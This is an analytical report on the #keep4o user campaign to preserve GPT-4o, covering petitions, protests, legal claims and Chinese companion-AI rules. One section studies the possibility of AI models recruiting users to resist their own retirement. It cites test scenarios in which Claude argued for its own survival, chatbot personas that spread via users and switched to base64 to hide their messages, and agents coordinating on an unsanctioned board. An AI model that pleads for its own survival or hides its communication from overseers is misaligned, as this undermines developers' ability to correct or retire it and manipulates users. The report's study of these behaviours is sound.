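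Other petitions have far fewer signatures. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, which opposes rerouting, had 513 in June. *Save GPT-4o*, which asks OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research, had 472 in October. That number understates support for open weights, because Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o* (2025) had 1,966 by May. But even if nobody signed both, the two open-weights petitions together have about a tenth of the main petition's support. Most signatories seem to want GPT-4o back in the ChatGPT menu, and few could run it at home.

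Supporters have also tried to embarrass OpenAI in public. When Altman appeared on the TBPN podcast a week before the retirement, the hosts received thousands of chat messages about GPT-4o, Fortune reported. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more". On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. According to 量子位, they brought hundreds of paper cranes and put up messages about how the model had helped them. One participant later wrote that they had presented their demands and left with nothing.

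Three days later, a different group protested outside the same building. Local News Matters (2026) reported that these demonstrators, some carrying "QuitGPT" signs, opposed OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* still described only a "small throng". However, QuitGPT claimed more than 700,000 cancelled subscriptions, a figure that Shankaran, the founder of an AI company, repeated without verifying. For #keep4o's cancellation strike, 量子位 mentions only users' screenshots and gives no total. A campaign against military AI can recruit people who have no favourite model, so it has a much larger pool of potential supporters than #keep4o.

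The campaigners have had no more visible success with officials. They asked the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI, and Damore's petition explains how to file a disability-discrimination complaint with the US Justice Department. Two researchers prepared a survey of 645 users for the justice departments of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The case file mentions no action by either state and says OpenAI never replied.

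The movement also sent a submission to the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, according to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum. It was one of about 1,600 written contributions, judging by the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

In late July 2026 opensource4o, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation, called on OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under a licence that would allow almost any use. It argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in August 2024. But OpenAI's assessment also rated persuasion a medium risk, which is closer to the complaints of the families suing the company. The assessment also predated the version the coalition wanted.

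### From "bring it back" to "don't delete it"

According to 量子位, supporters have asked for less and less. In August 2025 they wanted GPT-4o back. In September they wanted OpenAI to stop answering with another model under GPT-4o's name. By February they were asking for the weights, and in July the coalition added a fallback request that OpenAI promise not to delete them. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one developer had asked only whether the company keeps the weights of retired models.

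The retreat was less orderly than this suggests. Damore started the petition for open weights in August 2025, and *Save GPT-4o* was already asking OpenAI not to delete its older models in February. In May, the case file again included a request for full access or, failing that, a paid "Legacy Tier". The movement has mostly added requests that are easier to grant as the harder ones failed, and supporters continue to press for different things.

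A company can more easily agree to a smaller demand, but meeting it may gain users little. For example, storing the weights of a model like the one in the earlier cost example would cost about $100 a year. A promise to store them would leave OpenAI in full control and users unable to talk to the model, so it would not count as a constraint here.

On 7 October a supporter who posts as BlueBeba went further, proposing that OpenAI adopt a general policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights while keeping its training data and methods secret. BlueBeba accused OpenAI of calling GPT-4o too outdated to serve but too valuable to give away. These positions are compatible, because a model can be unprofitable to run while releasing it could still create legal risk or give competitors useful information. Still, a general policy is a better goal for a lasting movement than the return of one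 model, since it would also matter to people who become attached to later models.

### Whether the protest spreads

If #keep4o were becoming a movement for users of any model, later retirements should have produced campaigns of similar size. The petition to save Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners. IBTimes UK quoted a post that described Sonnet 4.5 as the closest replacement for models its users had already lost, including GPT-4o. Some of the same people were therefore protesting a second time, against a different company. This is evidence that devotion can carry over from one model to another, but the return of earlier protesters doesn't necessarily mean the movement is growing.

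The #Keep4o Community says user demand led Anthropic to delay Sonnet 4.5's retirement, but this is unconfirmed. IBTimes UK reported that the model had disappeared from the menu for some users, amid reports of bugs, so its return could have looked like a delay. Anthropic retired the model in November after roughly its minimum notice period, so any delay was at most a concession.

The campaign for Gemini 2.5 Pro looks weaker still. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* used #keep4o's arguments to urge Google to keep the model online, and the only visible reply recommended Google's feedback form. The petition *save chatgpt o3* had 52 signatures in late August, against a goal of 10,000.

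The arguments have spread much further than the membership. Supporters of GPT-4o cite Anthropic's promise to preserve weights, and supporters of Gemini cite GPT-4o. Some people have also combined their causes, as in the petition *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPTModels by Open-Sourcing GPT-4o and GPT-5.1*. The movement can also reach across languages, as when a Chinese version of the #keep4o press release appeared online. But people who love one model have little reason to campaign for another.

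### Two earlier protests by users

Lai compares #keep4o with earlier campaigns against online platforms, including Reddit's blackouts. In 2023 Reddit began charging the makers of independent apps for access to its data. The developer of one popular app, Apollo, estimated his bill at about $20 million a year. In June, volunteer moderators closed thousands of Reddit communities in protest, many of them for two days. Reddit depended on the moderators to run the site, which gave them far more leverage than #keep4o has ever had. The company still kept the charges and threatened to replace moderators who kept their communities closed, and Apollo shut down. In 2024 Reddit began requiring its permission before moderators could make a community private, so they could no longer easily repeat the protest.

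Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps that served disabled users. This is the most encouraging precedent for #keep4o, which also presents GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. Exempting a small group is a small concession, and it answers the complaint that is most awkward for the company to reject. But Reddit could identify the apps it exempted, whereas OpenAI would have to decide which users needed GPT-4o and accept the legal risk of serving them.

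Players of the online game World of Warcraft had more success. In 2016 its maker, Blizzard, used legal threats to shut down Nostalrius, an unofficial server where fans played the game as it had been a decade earlier. More than 200,000 people signed a petition for an official version. Blizzard announced one in November 2017 and released it in August 2019, included in the regular subscription.

The players had two advantages that GPT-4o's users lack. They were numerous relative to the size of the business, which had reported about 5.5 million subscribers in 2015. Fans also had the old game's software and could run it without Blizzard, which let them show that people would play it. They still waited more than three years. If OpenAI took as long after February 2026, GPT-4o would return in mid-2029. Blizzard also gained a product it could sell, so the case is evidence that a company may listen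 to devoted users when they point to a profit, but weaker evidence on whether they can force it to act at a loss.

### What the movement lacks

A lasting organisation needs money, and there is no sign that #keep4o has dues-paying members or paid staff. If everyone who signed the main petition gave $5 a month, the movement would raise $1.4 million a year, enough for a small office and some legal advice. If one in ten did, it would raise about $144,000, which might pay for one experienced organiser. Even one in ten may be optimistic, because signing a petition is free.

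The movement also lacks a credible threat to leave. If all 23,930 signatories paid $20 a month and cancelled together, OpenAI would lose $5.7 million a year, about what it earned every 75 minutes at its August 2026 revenue rate. Many have probably cancelled already, or never subscribed. Each time subscribers cancel after a failed protest, fewer remain who can threaten to cancel during the next one.

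However, the same group would be large enough to pay for a model. In the earlier cost example, serving 23,930 people would take six servers and three engineers, for about $2.6 million a year, or $9 a month each. If only a third of them joined, the price would be about $21. The Legacy Tier proposed in the case file would similarly charge subscribers extra for a version of GPT-4o that never changed, with a daily limit of, for example, 50,000 tokens. The proposal doesn't account for the engineers, what OpenAI could earn by using the chips for something else, or legal risk. But it gives OpenAI a reason to agree, which makes it more promising than a strike too small to notice.

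Allies could make up for the movements' small numbers. The Austrian organisation behind opensource4o is the clearest sign of outside help in the second half of 2026, but it has no obvious way to put pressure on an American company. Businesses would be more useful, because OpenAI depends on them and they too dislike short notice. Yet few protested when OpenAI gave developers only three months to stop using the last versions of GPT-4o. A joint campaign for longer notice is possible, but many devoted users regard that goal as secondary. In Wu's study, only 12% of the posts with demands asked for a fair transition.

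The movement's present style may also make it hard to attract political allies. In its press release, it accused OpenAI of "strategic theft" and suggested a link between GPT-4o's retirement and a "federal audit deadline". The deadline was for OpenAI to answer a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren about the company's finances. The letter was not an audit and was not about GPT-4o. Such language may hold committed supporters together, but a legislator's staff would check the claim and become warier of the movement's other claims.

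By October 2026 the movement had an institutional ally and a proposal that covered more than one model, and the effort to save GPT-4o had recently trended on X again. These small improvements in organisation haven't yet brought in many new people, and OpenAI still hasn't responded publicly, according to 量子位.

### How likely an organised victory is

There is about a 30% chance that, by the end of 2029, a group with paid staff or dues-paying members will have campaigned for users' access to AI models for at least two years. This is plausible because many people use chatbots for companionship, developers will keep retiring models, and an existing digital-rights group could take up the cause.

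If such an organisation exists, it has about a one in ten chance of winning a constraint from a leading developer by then. The constraint would most plausibly be a paid legacy service that the company would not have offered without a sustained campaign. This makes the overall outcome very unlikely, at about 3%. Organised users have a much better chance, about 40%, of winning at least one more concession from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, because a company can easily postpone a model's retirement by a few weeks.

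## Models that could organise their own supporters

The #keep4o movement has no known paid organiser, but until February 2026 its members could all talk to a system that writes letters, plans events and answers at any hour. A model that did an organiser's work on its own initiative might make a small group of devoted users much more effective. There is no confirmed case of this, but some reports describe milder behaviour that people could easily mistake for it.

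| Level | What it requires | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People love the model | A manner that people enjoy | Plentiful, above all for GPT-4o |
| 2. The model drafts campaign material on request | Good writing | Common |
| 3. The model urges users to defend it, unasked | Knowledge that it faces retirement, and a tendency to respond with an appeal | Arguments for its own survival in fictional tests; ambiguous reports from ordinary use |
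| 4. The model coordinates many users over time | Memory between chats, a way to message people first, a channel between copies and a stable aim | No confirmed case, though users have supplied some of the parts by hand |

An unprompted appeal needs only one conversation, but the model first has to learn that it faces retirement. Developers usually announce a retirement long after they finish training the model, so the information has to come from a web search, the developer's instructions or the user. Users who mention the retirement are often upset, which makes it hard to say how unprompted the appeal was.

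Coordinating supporters would be hard for a model because a developer runs many copies of it at once, and a copy talking to one person normally doesn't know what another copy has told someone else. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT remember a user's past chats, but that doesn't connect the user to anyone else. General chatbots also mostly wait for the user to write first, though some companion apps let characters send the first message. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in July 2026. This is evidence that copies can coordinate, but not that they recruit people.

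Copies of a model can also act alike without communicating, because they share weights. If news of the model's retirement led every copy to recommend whichever petition came first in a web search, thousands of people might sign it in a day. That would look like a campaign, but each copy would be responding to the news independently. In a coordinated campaign, each copy would act on what the others had done, for example by sending volunteers to whichever protest was short of people.

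### Advocacy on request

Some GPT-4o campaigners posted the model's output word for word, so AI-written advocacy already exists. Wu cites a more formal example, the 2026 preprint *Deprecation as dispossession*. Its listed authors are Luo and "Chen Ying Claude", apparently an instance of Anthropic's Claude. *Deprecation as dispossession* treats a model's retirement as a dispossession that can break up established relationships and ways of working, and argues that existing law and ethics don't deal adequately with such losses.

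The preprint appeared on SSRN, where researchers share papers, often before peer review. SSRN doesn't allow AI systems as authors because only people can take responsibility for the work, according to Elsevier's *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?* The credit is weak evidence that Claude was campaigning, because it doesn't show who had the idea or how much of the text Claude wrote, and a person still had to decide to publish the argument. The essays that Opus 3 published after its retirement also depended on human help.

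A developer can't easily prevent this kind of help. If OpenAI trained its models to refuse to write petitions for GPT-4o, supporters could use Claude or an open-weight model instead. Either could write a good letter without any bias towards GPT-4o.

Making letters easier to write probably changes fairly little, however. In the earlier example based on Olson's theory, if AI cut the cost of taking part from $50 to $5, a self-interested supporter would still have to value another year of the model at more than $500,000. AI mainly helps people who would have campaigned anyway and can now write more. Their letters may also count for less, because a letter that took a minute to write is much weaker evidence that the sender cares than one that took an evening.

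### The personas that users spread in 2025

Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the closest thing to unprompted appeals in ordinary use, chatbot personas that led their users to promote them. Typically, a GPT-4o user announced on Reddit in spring 2025 that their AI had "awakened" and began posting manifestos in the persona's words, often about spirals and consciousness. Some users campaigned for AI rights. Many also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", saved descriptions for recreating a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they produced the intended kind of persona about half the time.

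Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. The timing made an update to GPT-4o on 27 March a more likely cause than the memory feature, which arrived on 10 April. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Lopez credited the model with inspiring the campaign that brought it back, and suspected that this was not just luck.

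That suspicion goes well beyond the evidence. People who missed GPT-4o had their own reasons to protest, and the essay doesn't show that the model planned anything. Lopez also thought it most likely that the personas spread unintentionally and that most were not malicious.

The sample also has serious limits. Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand for people who fitted the pattern. This can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Even 2,000 cases would be only about one in 95,000 of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users that the essay assumes. Lopez named heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of other ChatGPT users.

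Reddit posts also show what people chose to publish, and seldom the conversation that led to it. In the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed, a prompt designed to awaken an AI. Those users had asked for roughly what they got, so some of these cases belong with advocacy on request.

Even a critical reply, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), said that nobody else had studied these users in such depth. Other readers objected to the comparison with parasites. One commenter argued that the users were acting as anyone might if they believed a sentient being needed help, and that their altruism was misguided but understandable. The commenter compared leaving out their beliefs to describing Christianity as a text that infects people. Lopez replied that the personas had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance. Others thought it more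 likely that the personas had reinforced feelings the users already had.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up on the same forum, asked what the comparison would predict. Epidemiology suggests one thing to check. Suppose that each person with such a persona leads, on average, *r* others to develop one. If *r* is below 1, every case that arises independently eventually produces

1 / (1 − r)

cases in total, counting itself. With *r* at 0.5, 100 independent cases become 200, and the spread stops when new independent cases stop. If *r* is above 1, the personas keep spreading without any help from the original model. The decline after August 2025 fits a value below 1, which would mean that the phenomenon depended on GPT-4o to keep producing new cases. But Lopez didn't measure the rate, and some users may simply have stopped posting in public.

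The personas could communicate crudely, because users copied messages from one chatbot to another and created forums where personas could "talk". In one exchange that Lopez decoded, two personas had switched to base64, an encoding that people can't easily read, so their users presumably no longer knew what they were passing on. The personas relied on users rather than software to carry their messages, and the exchange would end as soon as those users lost interest.

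### Echoing a user's grief

A language model produces a reply that fits the conversation. If someone writes that OpenAI is about to delete their companion and that they can't bear it, a fitting reply in the companion's voice may express fear and beg for help. Stories about machines that dread being switched off contain many examples of such pleas. The user may post the reply online, and it may lead other people to sign a petition. To an outside observer, this looks the same as a model pursuing its own survival.

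Lopez found evidence for both readings. A few personas rejected the beliefs about spirals and seemed to mirror their users' views, which suggests they were echoing their users. But people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, which suggests that the themes came from the model. One commenter had collected similar passages from several earlier models. Even so, a model can have a habit of writing about itself in a certain way without aiming to spread.

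An experiment could separate the two explanations better than Reddit posts can. Researchers could tell a model about its retirement in conversations with simulated users, some grieving, some indifferent and some pleased about the successor. If the model appealed for help in 30% of the conversations with grieving users and almost none of the others, it would probably be echoing them. If the rates for the three groups were 30%, 25% and 20%, a stable tendency would be more likely. The researchers could then block one route, such as links to petitions, and see whether the model tried another.

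A developer loses the same revenue from a cancelled subscription whether the model was echoing the user or pursuing a stable aim. The difference matters a great deal for what happens next, because an echo fades when the user calms down or leaves, while a model with a stable aim might adapt to whatever the developer did to stop it.

### What persuasion experiments say about self-advocacy

Models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. The researchers didn't tell anyone whether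 they were talking to a person or a machine.

The AI models, which included GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Opus, shifted opinion more than every group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Preparation or experience | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research, on positions they had helped choose | 4.6 |
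| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards. But the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it match their message length and writing speed.

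Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came mainly from the amount of information. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinion moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence. The AI could therefore influence what people did as well as what they said they believed.

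None of this shows that a model would campaign for itself. The researchers chose the cause and told the AI to argue for it, so they measured what it can do when asked.

The skill may not transfer well to this cause either. An argument about policy can draw on dozens of facts, whereas a companion's case for its survival rests mostly on what one person feels. A petition or letter written by AI also can't reply to each objection quickly and at length, as an AI can in conversation. The people who still talk to an old model are mostly on its side already, and the AI's lead over humans was only 3.7 points among people who started out fairly favourable to a position, compared with 8.7 among those who were fairly opposed, perhaps because they had less room to move.

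The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the same people again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, they detected no difference between the AI and the canvassers when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

An AI companion can return to the subject every day with someone who trusts it, an advantage the experiments didn't test. The researchers paired strangers for a single conversation on each issue, and they note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. They don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

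Suppose such appeals were very effective and raised the share of 100,000 devoted subscribers who would cancel from 10% to 25%. At $20 a month each, the developer's yearly loss would rise from $2.4 million to $6 million, still a trivial sum for OpenAI. Appeals from a default model would be more serious, because nearly all users talk to it. If one in 10,000 of 800 million weekly users signed a petition, that would be 80,000 signatures, more than three times as many as the largest petition for GPT-4o received. But developers usually make a model the default when it is new and retire it after most users have moved to a successor.

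### How models respond to replacement in tests

Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival in fictional test scenarios, which is the best evidence from a developer that a model can take its own side without a user's encouragement. Anthropic says earlier models did the same, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one release. The tests show what a model can do under threat, but they don't measure how often it would ask an ordinary user for help.

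Later evidence is less alarming. *Model Welfare* summarises one of Anthropic's system cards, which describe how a model behaved in tests before release. The summary reports that Claude considered retirement acceptable if the company archived its weights instead of deleting them. Seven versions of Claude also rated how they felt about 18 aspects of their situation, and gave the lowest ratings to retirement and having no say over their successors.

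A model can dislike retirement in this sense and still not resist it. These answers are also weak evidence of what it would do, because Anthropic wants to train its models to respond calmly to the subject, and training can change what a model says more than how it acts. Kang and colleagues found such a gap in models that sometimes broke workplace rules they had firmly committed to following.

In June 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 rated the overall alignment risk, roughly the danger from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as "very low". The rating is evidence against a hidden long-term plan, which coordination would require. It is weaker evidence against occasional pleas to sympathetic users, because such ratings mainly concern much more harmful behaviour.

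### What developers can do about it

Once a developer notices a pattern of appeals, it can retrain the model to discuss its retirement without asking for help. It can also monitor conversations for signs of recruitment, and limit what the model remembers and whether it may contact people first. But customers like memory, monitoring reduces their privacy, and a model that refused to discuss its retirement at all would frustrate people with honest questions. Retraining would also change the model that its admirers want to keep.

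With an old model, the developer can take the simpler option of retiring it sooner. Transcripts of a model recruiting people would support roon's argument against GPT-4o far better than the human campaign did, and would give the developer a safety reason to remove the model.

Developers have less control over personas on open-weight models. Lopez expected the personas to survive there even if the large companies suppressed them. But nobody can retire an open model, so a persona on one would not need to campaign for its survival. It could still help supporters of a closed model, though that would again be advocacy on request.

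### How likely unprompted appeals and coordination are

Chatbots have probably already made isolated appeals to users to oppose their retirement or alteration. If a chatbot with 800 million weekly users did this with one user in a million, it would appeal to 800 people. A documented pattern is a stricter test, which requires a developer or independent researchers to show by the end of 2029 that one leading developer's model made such appeals to at least 100 unrelated people, in ordinary use and without the users asking for help.

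The chance of this is about 60% if we count appeals to people who were already grieving. If we don't, it is about 25%, because developers have good reasons to train such behaviour out and outsiders rarely see private conversations. A developer that found the pattern might also fix it without publishing anything.

Coordination by the end of the 2020s is very unlikely, at about 4%. To count, it would need evidence that a leading developer's model had organised at least 1,000 people for a month or more to keep itself running or unchanged, with its copies responding to one another's work. There is perhaps an 80% chance that some widely used model will have the necessary memory, outreach and channels by then, since these also make it a better assistant. There is perhaps a 15% chance that such a model will also have a stable aim to preserve itself through its users. If it does, there is perhaps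 a 30% chance that it will get that far before its developer stops it and that someone will document the result. Multiplying these gives 3.6%. The 15% estimate is the least certain, and doubling it would raise the total to about 7%.

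## Courts, regulators and governments

Even a campaign that persuaded a developer could fail if a government forbade what the users wanted. In China, two of the largest chatbots withdrew their users' custom characters in July 2026, as new rules on emotional AI took effect. In the United States, legal pressure comes mainly from lawsuits, which give a developer a reason to retire a model that people love. Users can also have legal claims against a developer, though few would let them keep a companion.

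### What the Chinese rules say

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July and apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and teaching tools are exempt unless they also provide such interaction.

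According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), China's rules prohibit providers of these services from pandering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships, and from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and intervene when someone shows signs of being suicidal. Anyone launching such a service must submit a safety assessment to the authorities.

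The measures don't ban companions for adults, and a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026) shows that they encourage companionship for elderly people. The fines are small for companies of this size. A serious breach costs up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to twice that if it harms someone's life or health. The greater threat is that regulators can order a company to stop providing the service.

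### Why Doubao and Qwen withdrew their characters

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen told users on 3 July that their custom characters would end on 15 July. The notices cited only a "product function adjustment", 钛媒体 reported. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* gives an earlier date, 10 July, for the removal of Qwen's humanlike characters, and 15 July for its other custom agents. Tencent's Yuanbao had done the same in June.

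An unnamed ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer (2026) that the measures were the direct reason for removing the feature. Users had created too many characters for Doubao to check them all as the rules required, and some had turned practical tools, such as an English conversation partner, into lovers. Removing everything was the cheapest way to avoid the risk. ByteDance and Alibaba didn't answer the newspaper's questions.

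United Daily News (2026) reported a second explanation, that chatting with these characters used a lot of computing power and earned little. That may explain why the companies gave up the feature so readily, but not why they did so as the rules came into force. Regulators were also already acting against custom agents. By late June, Shanghai's internet regulator had overseen the removal of more than 14,000, some for gambling or making fake nude images.

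The companies removed more than the measures clearly required. Yicai (2026) noted that the authorities had promised different levels of supervision for different services but hadn't yet published the standards. Two legal scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), argued that the measures also defined key concepts poorly. A company that doesn't know exactly what is forbidden has good reason to remove any feature that might be, especially one that earns little.

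Companies with more at stake in companionship stayed in the market. ByteDance kept its separate companion app, Maoxiang, and MiniMax told the Economic Observer that it planned no major changes to its business. A lawyer told the newspaper that keeping a separate companion app was the cleanest solution, because the app and the main chatbot can then follow different rules. The law therefore pushed emotional relationships out of general-purpose chatbots and into companion apps.

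### How users responded

The notice gave users 12 days. One 19-year-old student had exchanged 280,000 messages with her virtual boyfriend, according to NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken*. Doubao let users keep their records but not export them all at once, so those with tens of thousands of messages had to select them one by one or find an unofficial tool. Some then rebuilt their companions elsewhere, with mixed results.

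Others fought the decision. 凤凰网 reported nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer-complaint sites, along with boycotts and bad reviews of the apps offered as replacements. Some users said they were suing, but the claims about lawsuits that spread through comment sections were unconfirmed. One man had 500 grams of fresh cow dung sent to the address of a platform's founder. Many campaigners denied any emotional dependence and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property", a sensible argument because the new rules treated dependence as the harm to prevent.

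By mid-August the platforms had not replied publicly to users' protests, and they had not accepted some users' offers to pay to keep their characters.

The case shows that a state can end relationships on a very large scale with little resistance from the companies involved. It is weaker evidence of how much pressure devoted users could apply elsewhere. Chinese users had little freedom to campaign against a government policy, and they directed nearly all their anger at the platforms, which couldn't change the rules. A thousand complaints is also fewer than three per million of Doubao's 382 million monthly users, though most of those users had probably never made a character.

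The state's control also has limits. The measures cover only services offered to the public in China, and Latham & Watkins thinks they probably don't apply to foreign providers. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home for private use isn't offering a service to the public. The July removals ended access to characters on particular platforms, but the underlying models stayed in use.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

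In the United States, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over his conversations with GPT-4o. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, four over suicides and the others over delusions or other psychological harm.

The plaintiffs say that much of what devoted users loved about GPT-4o was a design defect. They argue that its warmth, readiness to agree and memory of earlier conversations drew vulnerable people into dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility. In the Raine case, it argued that the teenager had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The families have to show that the model contributed to the harm, which is difficult when the person was already in distress.

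Such claims had already survived a first challenge in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed. The judge let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlements avoid a trial, so other developers have no verdict from these cases to show what they can safely offer.

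OpenAI was still facing lawsuits over emotional dependency in July 2026, according to The Decoder. In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, which normally pauses lawsuits against a company while the court handles its debts. 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month despite having about 12 million monthly users. Lawsuits had added to its costs, and it owed law firms about $2.6 million. That debt was less than a third of one month's loss, so unpaid legal bills alone didn't bankrupt the company, but the figure excludes settlements and fees it had already paid.

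### How liability changes the cost of a beloved model

Legal risk can outweigh the cost of running an old model. Suppose that 800,000 people use one, that one in 200,000 comes to serious harm each year in a way that leads to a lawsuit, and that each suit costs the developer $10 million on average. The expected cost is

(800,000 / 200,000) × $10 million = $40 million a year

or $50 per user. That is more than the $42 per user for chips and staff in the earlier cost example.

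Retiring the model doesn't remove all of this risk, because most users would move to its successor. If one in ten left and the successor were half as risky, the remaining risk would be $22.50 for each original user. Keeping the old model would therefore add $27.50 per user in legal costs. In the earlier example where only one in ten would cancel, keeping the model left the developer $20 per user ahead, before paying its engineers. With the added legal costs, it would be $7.50 per user behind.

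The harm rate and the cost per suit are invented, and the result depends heavily on both. If the risk were a tenth as high, it would add only $2.75 per user and the developer would still be ahead. But the calculation shows why a model can become less attractive to keep even as its users stay loyal and its chips get cheaper.

Each further suit also makes it harder for the developer to claim it didn't know about the danger. California allows punitive damages against a company that consciously disregards people's safety. Plaintiffs could easily argue that a developer did so if it kept a model for its most attached users after families had blamed that attachment for several deaths. A waiver might help with some adult users, but it wouldn't reliably protect the developer against claims over a minor who had lied about their age.

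### Whether the lawsuits hastened GPT-4o's end

The timing gives some support to the claim that the lawsuits influenced OpenAI. The company announced its safety router a week after the Raine suit. On 18 November, 12 days after the seven further suits, it gave notice that it would remove the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT from the API. Ten weeks later, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT too.

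The link to the router is the stronger of the two. On the day of the Raine suit, OpenAI publicly promised better handling of sensitive conversations, and the router addressed that problem directly. The November notice also has an ordinary explanation, since OpenAI had just released GPT-5.1 and companies often retire an old model when they have a new one.

OpenAI also kept earlier GPT-4o versions on the API long after February. This is only moderate evidence against a legal motive, because OpenAI could reasonably have considered the API less risky. The API's customers were software companies that built their own products with it, while the lawsuits mostly concerned ChatGPT, where OpenAI itself dealt with the person in distress.

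Retiring a model has legal drawbacks too. It can't undo past harm, and plaintiffs may present it as an admission. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures as evidence of negligence. But in 1974 the state's supreme court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. OpenAI's lawyers would have had to weigh that risk against the risk of new cases.

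There is about a 40% chance that GPT-4o would have stayed in ChatGPT for at least three months longer without the lawsuits. OpenAI would probably have retired it fairly soon anyway, because use was low and substitutes had arrived. The suits may also help preserve the model in storage, since a company in litigation has to keep relevant evidence, which could include the weights of a model involved in a disputed conversation.

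### American companion laws and the federal inquiry

New York and California have passed laws specifically about AI companions. Both are much narrower than the Chinese measures.

| Law | In force since | Main duties | Help for an adult whose companion is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts; regular reminders that the companion isn't human | None specific to withdrawal |
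| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Measures against suicide-related content; disclosure that the companion is AI; extra protection for known minors, including break reminders | None specific to withdrawal |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | No inducing dependence; no virtual partners for minors; safety assessments | Advance notice where possible; a way to copy past chats |

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California's law lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It defines a companion chatbot as any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with several exceptions. A general chatbot could fit that definition, so a developer that sells its model as a work tool may still be subject to the law.

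California was willing to regulate companion chatbots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering the chatbots to minors unless they could show that the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The Commission used a power meant for studying an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law. The companies' answers could still lead to enforcement. The Commission did not ask about a duty to keep old models available.

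The US Constitution may protect devoted adult users better than any of these laws. In the Garcia case, the judge let Character.AI assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. An American state that copied China's ban on inducing dependence and applied it to adults would probably face a challenge on those grounds. But the First Amendment restrains only governments, so it might stop a state from taking a companion away while leaving a developer such as OpenAI free to do so.

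### Claims that users could bring

Users' most direct claim is that a company misled them into paying. GPT-4o's supporters could cite Altman's October 2025 statement that OpenAI had no plans to retire the model, but this wasn't a promise to keep it. OpenAI's terms also require most disputes with American consumers to go to individual arbitration, where a user who proved they had renewed for three months because of Altman's statement might recover $60.

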